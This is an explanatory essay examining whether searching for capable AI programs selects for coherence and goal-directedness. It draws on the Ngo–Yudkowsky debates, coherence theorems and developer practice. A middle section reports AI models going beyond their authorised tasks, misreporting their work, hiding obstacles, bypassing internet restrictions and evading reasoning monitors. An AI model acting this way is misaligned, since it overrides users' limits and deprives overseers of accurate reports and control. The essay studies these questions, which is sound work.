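# Does the search for more capable AI programs select for coherence and goal-directedness?

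## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

In discussions of advanced AI, a system is coherent if its choices and steps fit together instead of cancelling one another out. It is goal-directed if it steers toward a particular outcome across varied circumstances and despite obstacles. Some writers on AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could do harm and how to prevent it, argue that people who look for programs that can do many hard things will mostly find coherent ones, whether or not they wanted coherence, and that a coherent enough program will behave as though it has a goal. If they are right, a company that was only trying to build a useful system could build one with goals that nobody chose. Otherwise, very capable programs might remain something like calculators, which work out whatever a person types in and then stop.

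### How training finds a program

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Developers choose the general shape of the formula, start the weights at random values, and run an automatic procedure that adjusts them until the network scores well on some measure. The result is a program in the ordinary sense, since it takes an input and computes an output, but nobody has written down the rules it follows, and they are hard to work out from the weights.

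The usual procedure is gradient descent. Suppose that L(w) measures how badly the network does with weights w. Calculus gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower L, and the procedure moves every weight a little in that direction:

w_new = w − η ∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the list of slopes and η is a small step size. Training repeats this update many times. It moves in small steps from the current program rather than comparing all possible programs and picking the best, so the order in which it reaches different programs matters. Only the score guides these steps, so a trait that doesn't improve the score gets no direct support, though it may develop alongside one that does.

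Language models begin with pretraining, in which a network goes through an enormous amount of text and, at each point, predicts the next fragment of a word. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that followed. If the network gave that fragment a 10% chance, its loss is 2.30, and raising the chance to 20% lowers the loss to 1.61. The loss measures only how well the network predicts, although much of the text comes from people who were trying to achieve things when they wrote it.

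Reinforcement learning comes closer to training for results. The network takes actions, such as writing an answer, making a move in a game or operating a computer. The training process then assigns those actions a number, called the reward, and changes the network's weights to raise the expected reward on future attempts. Each bounded attempt is called an episode. Researchers call the learned program a policy when they treat it as a rule that maps observations to actions. A single reward may come after hundreds of actions, so the training process also has to determine which of those actions to reinforce, a problem known as credit assignment. Reward is defined by its use in changing the program, and this definition does not imply that the program represents the reward, let alone cares about it.

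Researchers run a second search above this one, trying different network designs, data and rewards and keeping what performs well. Both searches exert selection pressure, meaning that they tend to keep programs with some property because that property raises the score being used. A breeder who selects dogs for speed will get dogs with long legs without measuring their legs. The argument is that selecting for capability likewise produces coherence, even if nobody measures coherence.

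### Three things that "coherence" can mean

Preference coherence means that choices fit a single consistent ranking of outcomes, so the chooser doesn't lose something for nothing. A café customer's preferences are incoherent if they will pay one coin to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and a third to swap juice for tea. After three swaps, the customer has tea again and three fewer coins. Decision theorists call such a cycle a money pump, and they have proved theorems that connect avoiding such losses with having a utility function, which gives each outcome a fixed score.

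Plan coherence means that the steps of a plan support one another toward a result and do not undo one another. For example, a cook shows plan coherence by starting the rice before the sauce so that both are ready at once, but not by salting the water and then pouring it away.

Consistency across attempts means giving the same answer, right or wrong, each time the same task is repeated. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is perfectly consistent in this sense.

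Something can have one of these properties without having the others. The scale, for example, has no plans. The café customer might repeat the same losing cycle every day, which would be entirely consistent across attempts but would still show incoherent preferences. A builder might skilfully put up a wall in March and just as skilfully take it down in April for no new reason. Each plan would be coherent, but the preferences behind them would not. Evidence that a program has one of these properties is therefore weak evidence that it has another, unless someone shows a link.

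Goal-directedness is a further property. A goal-directed system changes what it does when something blocks it, while still pursuing the same goal. A person looking for food will walk around a chair, try another shop or borrow from a neighbour. A wind-up toy carries out steps that fit together, but it stops when it hits a chair leg.

### Where the argument comes from

In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky held a series of written conversations on Discord, a chat service. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which set up the channels, and has long argued that alignment, the task of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend, is extremely difficult. Ngo, also an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, moderated. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to report any single point as his main idea, because what he argued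 for depended on what the other person doubted. The conversations are best read as a series of replies to particular questions, and no one in them lays out a finished proof.

Ngo began, on 5 September, by questioning whether intelligence and agency have to develop together. He thought it plausible that people could build systems much better than humans at understanding the world but much less inclined to pursue goals in it. He saw some evidence for this in GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before, which could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can train a system to be very good at driving red cars and find that it lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones, because the two problems have too much in common. He held that proving theorems, doing science and steering events overlap in a similar way, and that people who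 do not know what these tasks share will think they are more separable than they are. Ngo answered that ignorance can also have the opposite effect, because someone who does not know how various human abilities work will tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that a person who had never heard of eyes and ears would assume that anything able to see could also hear. So neither man's intuition about which abilities go together is enough to settle the argument.

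By 8 September the discussion had turned to what Yudkowsky calls consequentialism. He used the word for a search structure, not for the ethical theory. The search can be written as finding an input x, such as a plan or a series of muscle movements, that makes S(f(x)) high, where f is whatever the world does in response to x and S scores the result. He observed that a human placed in one environment gets food, and a human placed in a different environment gets food again, so something inside the human must in effect be finding movements that end in food. This is goal-directedness as defined above. Yudkowsky located it in the way varied inputs lead to a steady outcome, whatever machinery is responsible.

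Ngo then asked why, of all the minds that gradient descent might produce, we should expect strong general ones to be more common than other kinds that score just as well in training. Yudkowsky replied that it depends on how hard the process optimises. He said that some problems are hard because they contain many subproblems, and that an easy way to solve them all is to use patterns that share some coherence, which carries over from one subproblem to the next. He argued that many possible orders of search will find something like that before they find a separate solution for every problem. He added that he did not expect this from the kind of network behind GPT-3, even with large amounts of gradient descent, but that he could be wrong.

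The passage that later writers quote came near the end of the same day. Ngo asked how far explicit thinking about utility functions was responsible for the behaviour under discussion. Yudkowsky replied that explicit reflection might come later, after a stage in which the tasks are hard enough that "you need to stop stepping on your own feet". Ngo asked whether he meant something like self-control, or the ability to think about one's own thinking. Yudkowsky said no and gave an example. A person trades five apples for an item on Monday, trades the item for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. If each trade is a free choice, it implies that the person values what they receive at least as much as what they give up. Together, the trades imply that the person values four apples at least as much as five. No single ranking allows this if the person prefers more apples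 to fewer and hasn't changed their mind since Monday.

Yudkowsky claimed that training removes such losses one at a time, and that the many local repairs add up. He compared the result to a laser, whose light comes out aligned although nothing inside enforces the alignment at every point. He called the trained system's coherence an "imperfect bounded shadow of a higher unbounded structure", by which he meant that the higher structure was utility. His other examples were a cat crossing a room without tripping over itself, and a long chain of arithmetical thoughts, many of them branching apart and rejoining, that ends in a statement that is still true and still about numbers.

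The arithmetic case is the clearest, because local correctness is provably enough. If the premises are true and every step preserves truth, the conclusion is true, however long the chain. With preferences, problems can appear only at the level of the whole set. The café customer's choice between any two drinks is reasonable, but the three choices together lead to a loss. A training process that corrected each pair of options separately could leave such cycles in place, so local corrections will produce a global ranking only if some tasks make the longer cycles cause losses.

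Yudkowsky's use of the word in this passage covers both trades and bodily movement, and so both preference coherence and plan coherence. Soares made the connection explicit in notes of 12 September, which are included in the published record of Ngo and Yudkowsky's exchanges. He wrote that a plan can trip over itself by trading five oranges for two apples and then two apples for four oranges, as if one part of the plan needed apples and another part needed oranges. He said that plans that avoid this "lase". Soares thought that a plan that brings wealth to whoever follows it in almost any circumstances must contain ways of noticing trouble and correcting course, whatever produced the plan. He also wrote that, as he understood Yudkowsky's view, generic training tends to make a system's plans lase much as it tends to make its beliefs true. He noted that the underlying theorems leave open the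 direction in which a plan must lase. Nobody in these exchanges discusses consistency across attempts.

A year later, in September 2022, someone asked on an internet forum why people were sure that an AI would want anything without an outside push. One reply quoted the laser passage and summarized the argument in a few sentences about research, reward and credit assignment. That summary is the closest thing to a compact statement of the argument.

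### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, with the conversations filling in what the short version leaves unsaid, it runs as follows.

1. Capabilities research, the work of making AI systems able to do more, is a search for programs that do many different things.
2. Doing hard things takes some degree of coherence.
3. Coherence is a skill that different tasks share, so a search tends to come across it early, before it finds a separate solution for each task.
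4. Rewards strengthen coherence further, and so does any process inside the program that gives more influence to the parts that contributed to success. Both do this only so far as they assign credit correctly.
5. A program that does impressive things therefore probably has a general skill of being coherent, along with a tendency toward growing coherence.
6. Having that tendency amounts to wanting something.

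The first, fourth and fifth steps come from the 2022 reply, including the fourth's condition about correct credit and the fifth's "probably". Yudkowsky and Soares both state the second. The third is Yudkowsky's answer about the order of search, which the 2022 reply repeats as the claim that a system can generalise on coherence because instances of coherence have a lot in common. The fourth also has a precursor in Ngo and Yudkowsky. When Ngo asked where in a cat's brain the mouse-catching purpose sits, Yudkowsky replied that when a cat fails to catch a mouse, little pieces all over its brain are adjusted. The adjusted pieces later work towards the same end because of that shared history, even if none of them is running a search.

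The second and third steps are claims about what is likely, not what is necessary. When Ngo paraphrased the position as saying that an AI able to solve very difficult tasks "will need to be able to" search in a general way, Yudkowsky objected that very little is necessary across the whole range of possible designs. He was claiming that people are likely to build AIs that search this way first, because such designs are easier to find. But he thought a non-agentic program that proved formal theorems at a superhuman level was plausibly much easier to build than a dangerous general system. The two steps are therefore stronger for some kinds of work than for others.

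Ngo pressed this weak point in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, which he set out on 25 September. He started from the observation that AI systems had met several of the field's "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people had expected to be necessary. If hard tasks keep turning out to need less generality than expected, a list of impressive achievements supports the second step less than it appears to.

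"Growing coherence" in the fifth step is ambiguous. It might describe the training run, in which each version of the program is a little more coherent than the last because training keeps removing mistakes that hurt performance. Or it might describe the finished program, which would notice conflicts among its own aims and work to remove them. Selection for coherent behaviour supports the first reading fairly directly. The second needs further support, since a program can behave coherently on the tasks it meets without having any disposition to make itself more coherent. The 2022 reply describes a skill together with a "dynamic", which suggests the second reading, but it gives no separate reason for it.

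The reader must supply almost all of the sixth step. The 2022 reply was written to answer a question about wanting, but its argument stops at coherence. The questioner immediately wrote back that they could not see how coherence would produce anything like an internal push to act. The response repeated the point about selection and did not explain the push. In the earlier conversations, Ngo had proposed a system that only works out plans for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky replied that it would be somewhat safer, but would become the dangerous kind once someone gave it the actual world as its hypothesis. That makes wanting less important to the danger, but it does not show that the planner wants anything while no one is asking it for plans. The discussion of utility did not settle the question between them either. When they met again on 14 September, Ngo listed what Yudkowsky meant by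 utility functions among the topics still to discuss.

A later essay, *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, closes the gap by asserting that a system's ability to carry out long projects, such as novel large-scale engineering, and its display of "want"-like behaviour are more or less the same fact. A critic replied that a system may be good at identifying which action would produce the most X without wanting X. The critic proposed asking the same system how to produce the most Y, to see whether it still pursues X or is merely good at working out which actions lead to which results.

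## Is AI capabilities research a search for programs that do many different things?

The claim that capabilities research looks for programs that do many different things is the easiest step to check, because companies publish a good deal about what they train for and sell. The claim holds up well for the largest developers' general models. But developers have aimed much of their reward training at mathematics and code, and they sometimes reject a more capable program because of how it behaves. How much these exceptions matter depends on where selection happens. Training selects among settings of a network's weights, developers select among networks and training methods, and customers select among finished products.

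### How strong each kind of selection is

Suppose a developer trains 64 networks and keeps the best one. Identifying one network among 64 takes log₂ 64 = 6 yes-or-no answers, so the choice conveys at most 6 bits of information. This limits how much the choice can favor any trait. If a trait turns up by chance in a fraction p of training runs, the probability that at least one of the 64 networks has it is at most 64p. The probability that the winner has it is therefore also at most 64p, however useful the trait is. For example, a trait that appears in one run out of 6,400 will be in the winner at most 1% of the time.

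Now take a single run of reinforcement learning, with 10,000 tasks and 100 attempts at each. The number of tasks is only an illustration, and the number of attempts is at the low end of some informal guesses. In a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one participant guessed 100 to 1,000 attempts for a hard programming task and another thought 10,000 more likely. If the network passes a task with probability q, a pass-or-fail grade conveys on average

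H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. This is 1 bit when q is one half, about 0.29 bits when q is 5%, and nothing when the network always passes or always fails. At a 5% pass rate, a million grades convey at most about 290,000 bits, or nearly 50,000 times as much as the choice among 64 networks.

The zeros at either end fit how developers choose training tasks. Barber and Denain, writing in a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, gathered the views of 18 people who build or use reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks. Several wanted a model to succeed at a task at least once in 64 or 128 attempts before they trained it on that task. One suggested discarding a task once the model passes about 70% of the time, to make room for harder ones.

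The 290,000 bits are an upper limit, and most of them probably concern details of particular tasks. Nobody knows what share bears on a trait as general as coherence. Training can also build a trait gradually through weight updates, whereas a developer who chooses among 64 finished networks can only keep a trait that one of them already has. If capabilities research selects for coherence, most of that selection probably happens during training.

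Pretraining supplies even more information, because a fragment of text to which the network assigned a 10% probability conveys about 3.3 bits, and developers train on trillions of fragments. The text covers almost every subject people write about, but pretraining selects for *doing* many things only indirectly, insofar as predicting an engineer's next sentence requires some of what the engineer knows. Reinforcement learning selects for doing many things directly, but only on the tasks that people have built.

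Developers' choices therefore matter more than we would estimate by counting bits. If a developer replaces half of the 10,000 programming tasks with accounting tasks, that one decision makes about half of the grades push the weights in a new direction. Choices also accumulate. If a developer keeps the best of 64 candidates in each of ten rounds, and starts each new round from variations on the last winner, those choices could convey up to 60 bits.

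Customers usually choose among only a few comparable products, and buying one doesn't change a model's weights. They influence models through developers, who want their money. OpenAI and Anthropic are competing to appeal to a broader mix of business customers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers can also influence training more directly. Barber and Denain point out that companies such as Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can use data from their customers to build training tasks.

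### The evidence for breadth

Ten years ago, a business would have needed separate programs to translate letters, sort complaints and check invoices. Developers now sell one model for all three jobs. OpenAI announced its September 2026 flagship model in *GPT-6 Astra*, where it claimed the best results anywhere in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. Its examples included a circuit board, a tax form, a car transmission and a search for a paediatrician. OpenAI reported that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, made gains on tests of multistep office work, scientific computing, the interpretation of biological data and legal assignments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Because OpenAI was selling these models, its claims are weak evidence of how good they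 are, but much better evidence of what it was trying to achieve.

Developers also use measures that combine many tests. Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index, which condenses a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 has a section on an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). In a plain average of 20 tests, a trick that adds ten points on one test raises the average by half a point, while a skill that adds two points on every test raises it by two. Epoch's calculation is more complicated, but choosing between networks by a combined score will still tend to favour skills that help on many tests.

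Reinforcement learning researchers have begun to scale up the variety of training as well as computing power. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes recent work as adding more kinds of problem and more kinds of setting in which a model acts. It proposes also varying the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. For example, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi trained its model on code debugging, terminal commands, web development and general tool use, and ran more than 10,000 software containers at once to hold the programming environments.

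*RLVE* (2025) provides the best evidence that training on more varied tasks improves performance on unfamiliar ones. It trained four language models separately on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, with each collection including all the smaller ones and other conditions kept the same. It then tested the models on 50 environments that none had trained on. Larger collections consistently gave better results for all four models. A developer who wants good performance on unfamiliar problems therefore has a reason to train on many kinds of task. All the environments, including the 50 used for testing, had answers that a program could check, so the experiment doesn't show that the benefit extends to work without such answers. It also doesn't show whether the models learned one shared procedure or many separate ones.

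Spending on these environments supports the same conclusion. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a year. Their interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, and one mentioned about $300,000 for a good imitation of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack. Interviewees expected rapid growth in environments for office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

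One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should not be "disparate" and should draw on common skills. Yudkowsky treated the overlap between hard tasks as a fact about the tasks themselves. If developers also choose tasks because they overlap, the search covers a narrower range of tasks than "many different things" suggests, but it selects even more strongly for shared skills.

### Where the search is narrower

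A large number of environments can all involve the same kind of work. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes a method for scaling environments "to millions". Each environment is a software repository, and the model has to change the code so that a test script passes. The researchers used this method on Qwen3-Max-Thinking, then Alibaba's flagship model. The tasks do vary, because the repositories have different programming languages and faults, but even a million of them would not include work such as negotiation or nursing.

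Code and mathematics came first because a computer can easily check the answers. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that these were still the most plentiful kinds of task, although one thought mathematics might be shrinking and another said it transferred less well to other abilities. One environment builder said that companies concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". The need to quantify results affects training even within programming. Some solutions that pass the same unit tests are much better engineered than others, but a pass-or-fail grade rewards them all equally.

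Narrow training can still produce broad ability. Xiaomi's researchers found that large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks also improved their model's performance on other tool-using tasks, mathematics and general reasoning, and concluded that it develops "broadly transferable problem-solving capabilities". This is a developer's report on its own model, and pretraining had already given the model broad knowledge to build on. If the result holds more generally, the concentration on code is a weaker objection to the argument than it first appears, because training on one kind of work would strengthen abilities used in many others. But breadth would then be partly a side effect of the search rather than its aim.

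Capabilities research also includes much work on specialised systems. A dedicated chess engine plays far better than any person and does nothing else. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, helped to win two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A general model can use such programs as tools, so its developers don't need it to outperform them. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and Gorbatovski, 2026) analysed more than 2,000 publications on reinforcement learning and found that the field had split into a branch dominated by language models and another concerned with generalising within particular domains. Specialised research therefore remains a substantial part of the field, though publication counts measure researchers' effort, not how well their systems work.

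A company that sells general models may also make specialised ones. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work announced on 5 November 2026. Its name suggests it was adapted from the general model, in which case it started with whatever the broad search had found. The step is therefore too sweeping as a claim about all AI research, but the argument depends on it only for the most general systems, where it is largely right.

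### Selecting for obedience and restraint

Developers also want programs that follow instructions, stay within users' limits and refuse some requests, and they both train and test for these traits. OpenAI reports that it made changes aimed at alignment at every stage of training GPT-6 Astra, from choosing pretraining text to grading attempts in reinforcement learning. It also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as high risk. The weight updates, where selection is strongest, therefore favor restraint as well as success at tasks.

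OpenAI makes further choices during training. In *How we measure alignment*, the company describes counting signs of misbehaviour from one training step to the next and using the counts to help decide whether to continue a run or change it. Its tests of GPT-6.2 check whether the model gets around explicit prohibitions, hides obstacles from users, exceeds its permissions or carries out unauthorised requests from other AI agents.

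A company can only select for restraint as well as it can measure it, and a model that shows restraint on one test may not show it on another. In summer 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. But the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in its own simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

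OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer putting behaviour ahead of capability. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it told users about its work.

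Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra was also less prone to "model laziness", in which a model makes less effort when a task becomes difficult. Mint reported that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. Persisting despite obstacles is part of goal-directedness, and a model can treat the lack of a user's permission as another obstacle. The case is a small piece of evidence that training for success on hard tasks can strengthen goal-directed behaviour beyond what a developer wants, but it involves only one model, and the explanation comes from the company that made it.

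A decision not to release a model conveys at most one bit of information and does not change the model's weights. The developer's next steps may matter more. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning for use in later versions. Around the same time, OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems because a different model had bypassed its internet restrictions. Bloomberg reported in November that training had recently resumed, after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access.

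OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. According to OpenAI, as relayed by Mowshowitz, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a fault similar to one of the complaints about GPT-6.1 Astra. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks that similar scores on such tests indicate worse alignment, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve. OpenAI has some evidence that its tests remain useful, since models that did better on one of them also tended to do better in real use. OpenAI's standards for behaviour stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but they did not require the next model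 to behave better than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale.

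## What do the coherence theorems prove about a program selected for success?

Yudkowsky linked coherence to utility by relying on mathematical results that people in AI safety call coherence theorems. These theorems concern choosers who have preferences. Someone else scores a program in training, so the theorems apply to it directly only if getting a lower score is the same as doing worse by its own preferences.

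### How a loss reveals an inconsistency

Suppose that the trader in Yudkowsky's example, who turns five apples into four, starts with 20. One round changes what they hold as follows:

20 apples → 15 apples and the item → 15 apples and 2 oranges → 19 apples

Now suppose that a function u gives every holding a fixed score, and that the trader never accepts a trade that lowers the score. Then

u(20 apples) ≤ u(15 apples + item) ≤ u(15 apples + 2 oranges) ≤ u(19 apples)

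and 19 apples must score at least as high as 20. No scoring allows this if more apples are better. Someone willing to take the other side of the trades could repeat them 16 times, gaining an apple each time, until the trader had four apples left and could no longer afford the item.

In decision theory, one strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the chooser cares about and worse in none. Keeping the 20 apples dominates going round the circle. Each round leaves the trader with the same number of oranges and one apple fewer, so we don't need to know how much they like oranges.

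Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, uses the same idea to get a positive result. He imagines a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A $1 million liver transplant saves one life, and a $100,000 dialysis machine saves three. If the administrator pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could swap them, save two more lives and spend $900,000 less. Once no such swap remains, his choices are consistent with a single price per life, at least for options that are small compared with his budget. He need not have a price in mind. If he accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 a life, rejects everything above $600,000 and never meets an option in between, any price in that range fits his choices equally well.

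This is probably the most useful case for thinking about selection. If a hospital board kept replacing administrators according to how many lives they saved, it would tend to end up with one whose spending was consistent with a single price per life saved, even if nobody on the board had heard of utility. But the board would have chosen lives saved as the measure of success.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

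The best-known theorem about utility comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It deals with lotteries, which are options that give each possible outcome some probability. Their four axioms are conditions on how a chooser compares lotteries:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
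- Independence: a chooser who prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble that gives X with some probability, and Z otherwise, to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a chooser satisfies all four axioms if and only if some function u gives each outcome a number such that the chooser always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

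EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability of outcome o₁, and so on.

We can build these numbers for a café customer who prefers coffee to tea and tea to juice. We give coffee a utility of 1 and juice a utility of 0, then find the gamble between coffee and juice that the customer considers exactly as good as tea. If that gamble has a 70% chance of coffee, tea has a utility of 0.7. Now the customer must choose between a coin flip for tea or juice and a 40% chance of coffee with juice otherwise. By independence, we can replace the tea with the equally good gamble, so the coin flip is as good as a 35% chance of coffee. The customer must therefore prefer the 40% chance. Doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, would change none of these choices.

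Neither the axioms nor the conclusion refers to trades, losses or exploitation. Getting from "avoids losses" to "has a utility function" requires showing that a chooser who breaks an axiom can lose out as a result. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives such an argument for each of the four axioms. Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* doesn't mention the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and a reviewer complains in a review posted under it that critics who know only that theorem misunderstand what the debate is about.

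Some other results do concern losses directly, but they constrain only what a person believes, not what the person wants. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on heads and 70 cents for one worth a dollar on tails. If they buy both, they pay $1.30 for a certain return of $1. Bets like these, called Dutch books, show that a person's degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability.

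### The agent that only twitches

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. His example was a robot that does nothing but twitch. We can assign a utility of 1 to a complete history of everything the robot meets and does if every action in it is the one this robot would take, and 0 otherwise. The robot then gets the highest possible utility however it twitches. We could do the same for a stone or for the apple trader. If the trader wanted to go round by way of oranges, it gave up the missing apple for something it wanted.

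People often have preferences about how things happen. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. The traveller ends up back where they started with less money, but nobody has exploited them, because they wanted to spend time in Paris.

A money pump therefore shows a loss only after we have decided what counts as an outcome. The apple trader is incoherent if outcomes are holdings of fruit, but no behaviour is incoherent if outcomes are whole histories. Shah concluded that we can't infer that a system is goal-directed from the fact that it maximises expected utility, because the twitching robot does too.

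One reply changes the question from whether we *can* describe a system as a maximiser to whether doing so helps us predict it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) compares two computer programs that predict the robot. One prints "twitch" repeatedly. The other models the whole world, works out what each possible movement would lead to, and picks the movement that scores highest on the made-up utility function. The second program is much longer and predicts no better. A chess program, however, is often easier to predict by asking what would win the game than by working through its code by hand. On this view, a system is goal-directed if treating it as a maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. Shah thought the idea was useful but proved too much as an argument for danger. Many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal,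 and they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace accepts that any behaviour could belong to a coherent agent, as Shah's construction shows, but she denies that this makes coherence irrelevant to what AI systems will do. Coherence could still make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others, and forecasts of how advanced AI will behave depend on those probabilities.

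She also argues that coherence depends on what happens inside an agent as well as on what it does. Two couples might both be sitting in parked cars, one because they are enjoying the rest and the other because they can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they agree. Similarly, we can invent a utility function that perfectly fits the behavior of a twitching creature, but if the creature's real preferences conflict, that function describes it falsely. A creature that can notice such a conflict and change itself has some reason to do so, and it will behave differently afterwards.

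Her more practical example is an assistant program that arranges a gym membership at $5 a week, then agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the classes that raised the price. An observer could make up a preference that fits all three choices, such as a preference for saying yes. But if the program actually prefers its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently from one choice to the next, it has wasted money by its own standards.

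Grace describes three ways such waste could lead to more coherence. An agent might reform its own preferences. The process that makes the agent, whether a designer or a selection procedure aimed at success, might favour coherent versions. Or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones. She mainly discusses the first, and says she expects the other two to be similar but hasn't thought them through. This leaves a gap in the argument about capabilities research, because training is an example of the second. She notes in a footnote, though, that the gym program's makers and users would also rather have the money, so they have a similar reason to correct it.

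Grace guesses that a more coherent agent would usually also be more goal-directed. For example, a creature might be indifferent about buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, so it might sell a red ball for ten blue ones and buy it back for fifteen. If something corrects this, the creature is more likely to settle on a price of about twelve than to develop a taste for a particular sequence of red and blue. It would still trade balls, but with less waste. Waste also weakens an agent's effect on the world. Two people who keep taking the wheel from each other to drive to different places get less far than either would alone. These are hypotheses about typical cases. Grace says that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

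In the comments under Grace's essay, Shah replied that she had misunderstood which argument he was attacking. He meant the argument that starts from superintelligence alone, adds the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and concludes that the agent will seek power and kill everyone. He had no objection to an argument that starts from an agent that already cares about fairly simple things. He thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system would not really care about anything, and questionable whether GPT-3 really cared about anything.

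Grace then suggested separating weak goals from strong ones. A system has weak goals if it has some drive toward something at least some of the time, and strong goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. On this account, coherence pressure can turn weak goals into strong ones, but it is doubtful whether intelligence leads to weak goals in the first place. Shah basically agreed. Both also thought that the pressure probably disappears in a system with no goals, and that its strength in other systems is unclear.

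That agreement is a problem for the argument that a search for capable programs produces wanting. In the 2022 summary, the argument goes from coherence to wanting, but the version that Shah and Grace accept requires a little wanting at the start. The theorems can at most show what happens to that wanting later, so something else, such as the way training works, would have to explain where it comes from.

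Grace soon summarized the position for AI Impacts, a research group, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Shah approved. The summary gives four conditions that must roughly hold before incoherence leads an agent to change without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the problem, which may be hard if it lies in the relationships among many preferences. The chance of loss must be big enough to be worth attention. The agent must respond by becoming more coherent, rather than, for example, by deciding that losing the money was good because each exchange was good. It must also be able to change its own preferences. AI Impacts adds that even where the pressure exists, it may for all we know be so weak that it often doesn't matter.

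Most trained programs today probably fail at least one of these conditions, since a program in use doesn't normally rewrite its own weights. Training doesn't require them, because gradient descent can change a program that has detected nothing. AI Impacts allows for an outside party with power over the agent, but adds that this party may just want the agent's preferences to match its own. The agent would then become more coherent only as a by-product, and only to the extent that the outside party was coherent.

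Ngo was less satisfied, and complained in the comments that nobody had explained what it would mean for a real system to be an expected utility maximiser. Grace appeals to preferences inside the agent, but in a footnote she explains a preference as a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes. That brings back the problem of inferring preferences from behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the health points of video game characters, who die when their points reach zero. Health points obviously have something to do with health, and one could prove theorems about them, but the theorems wouldn't explain what health is in a person.

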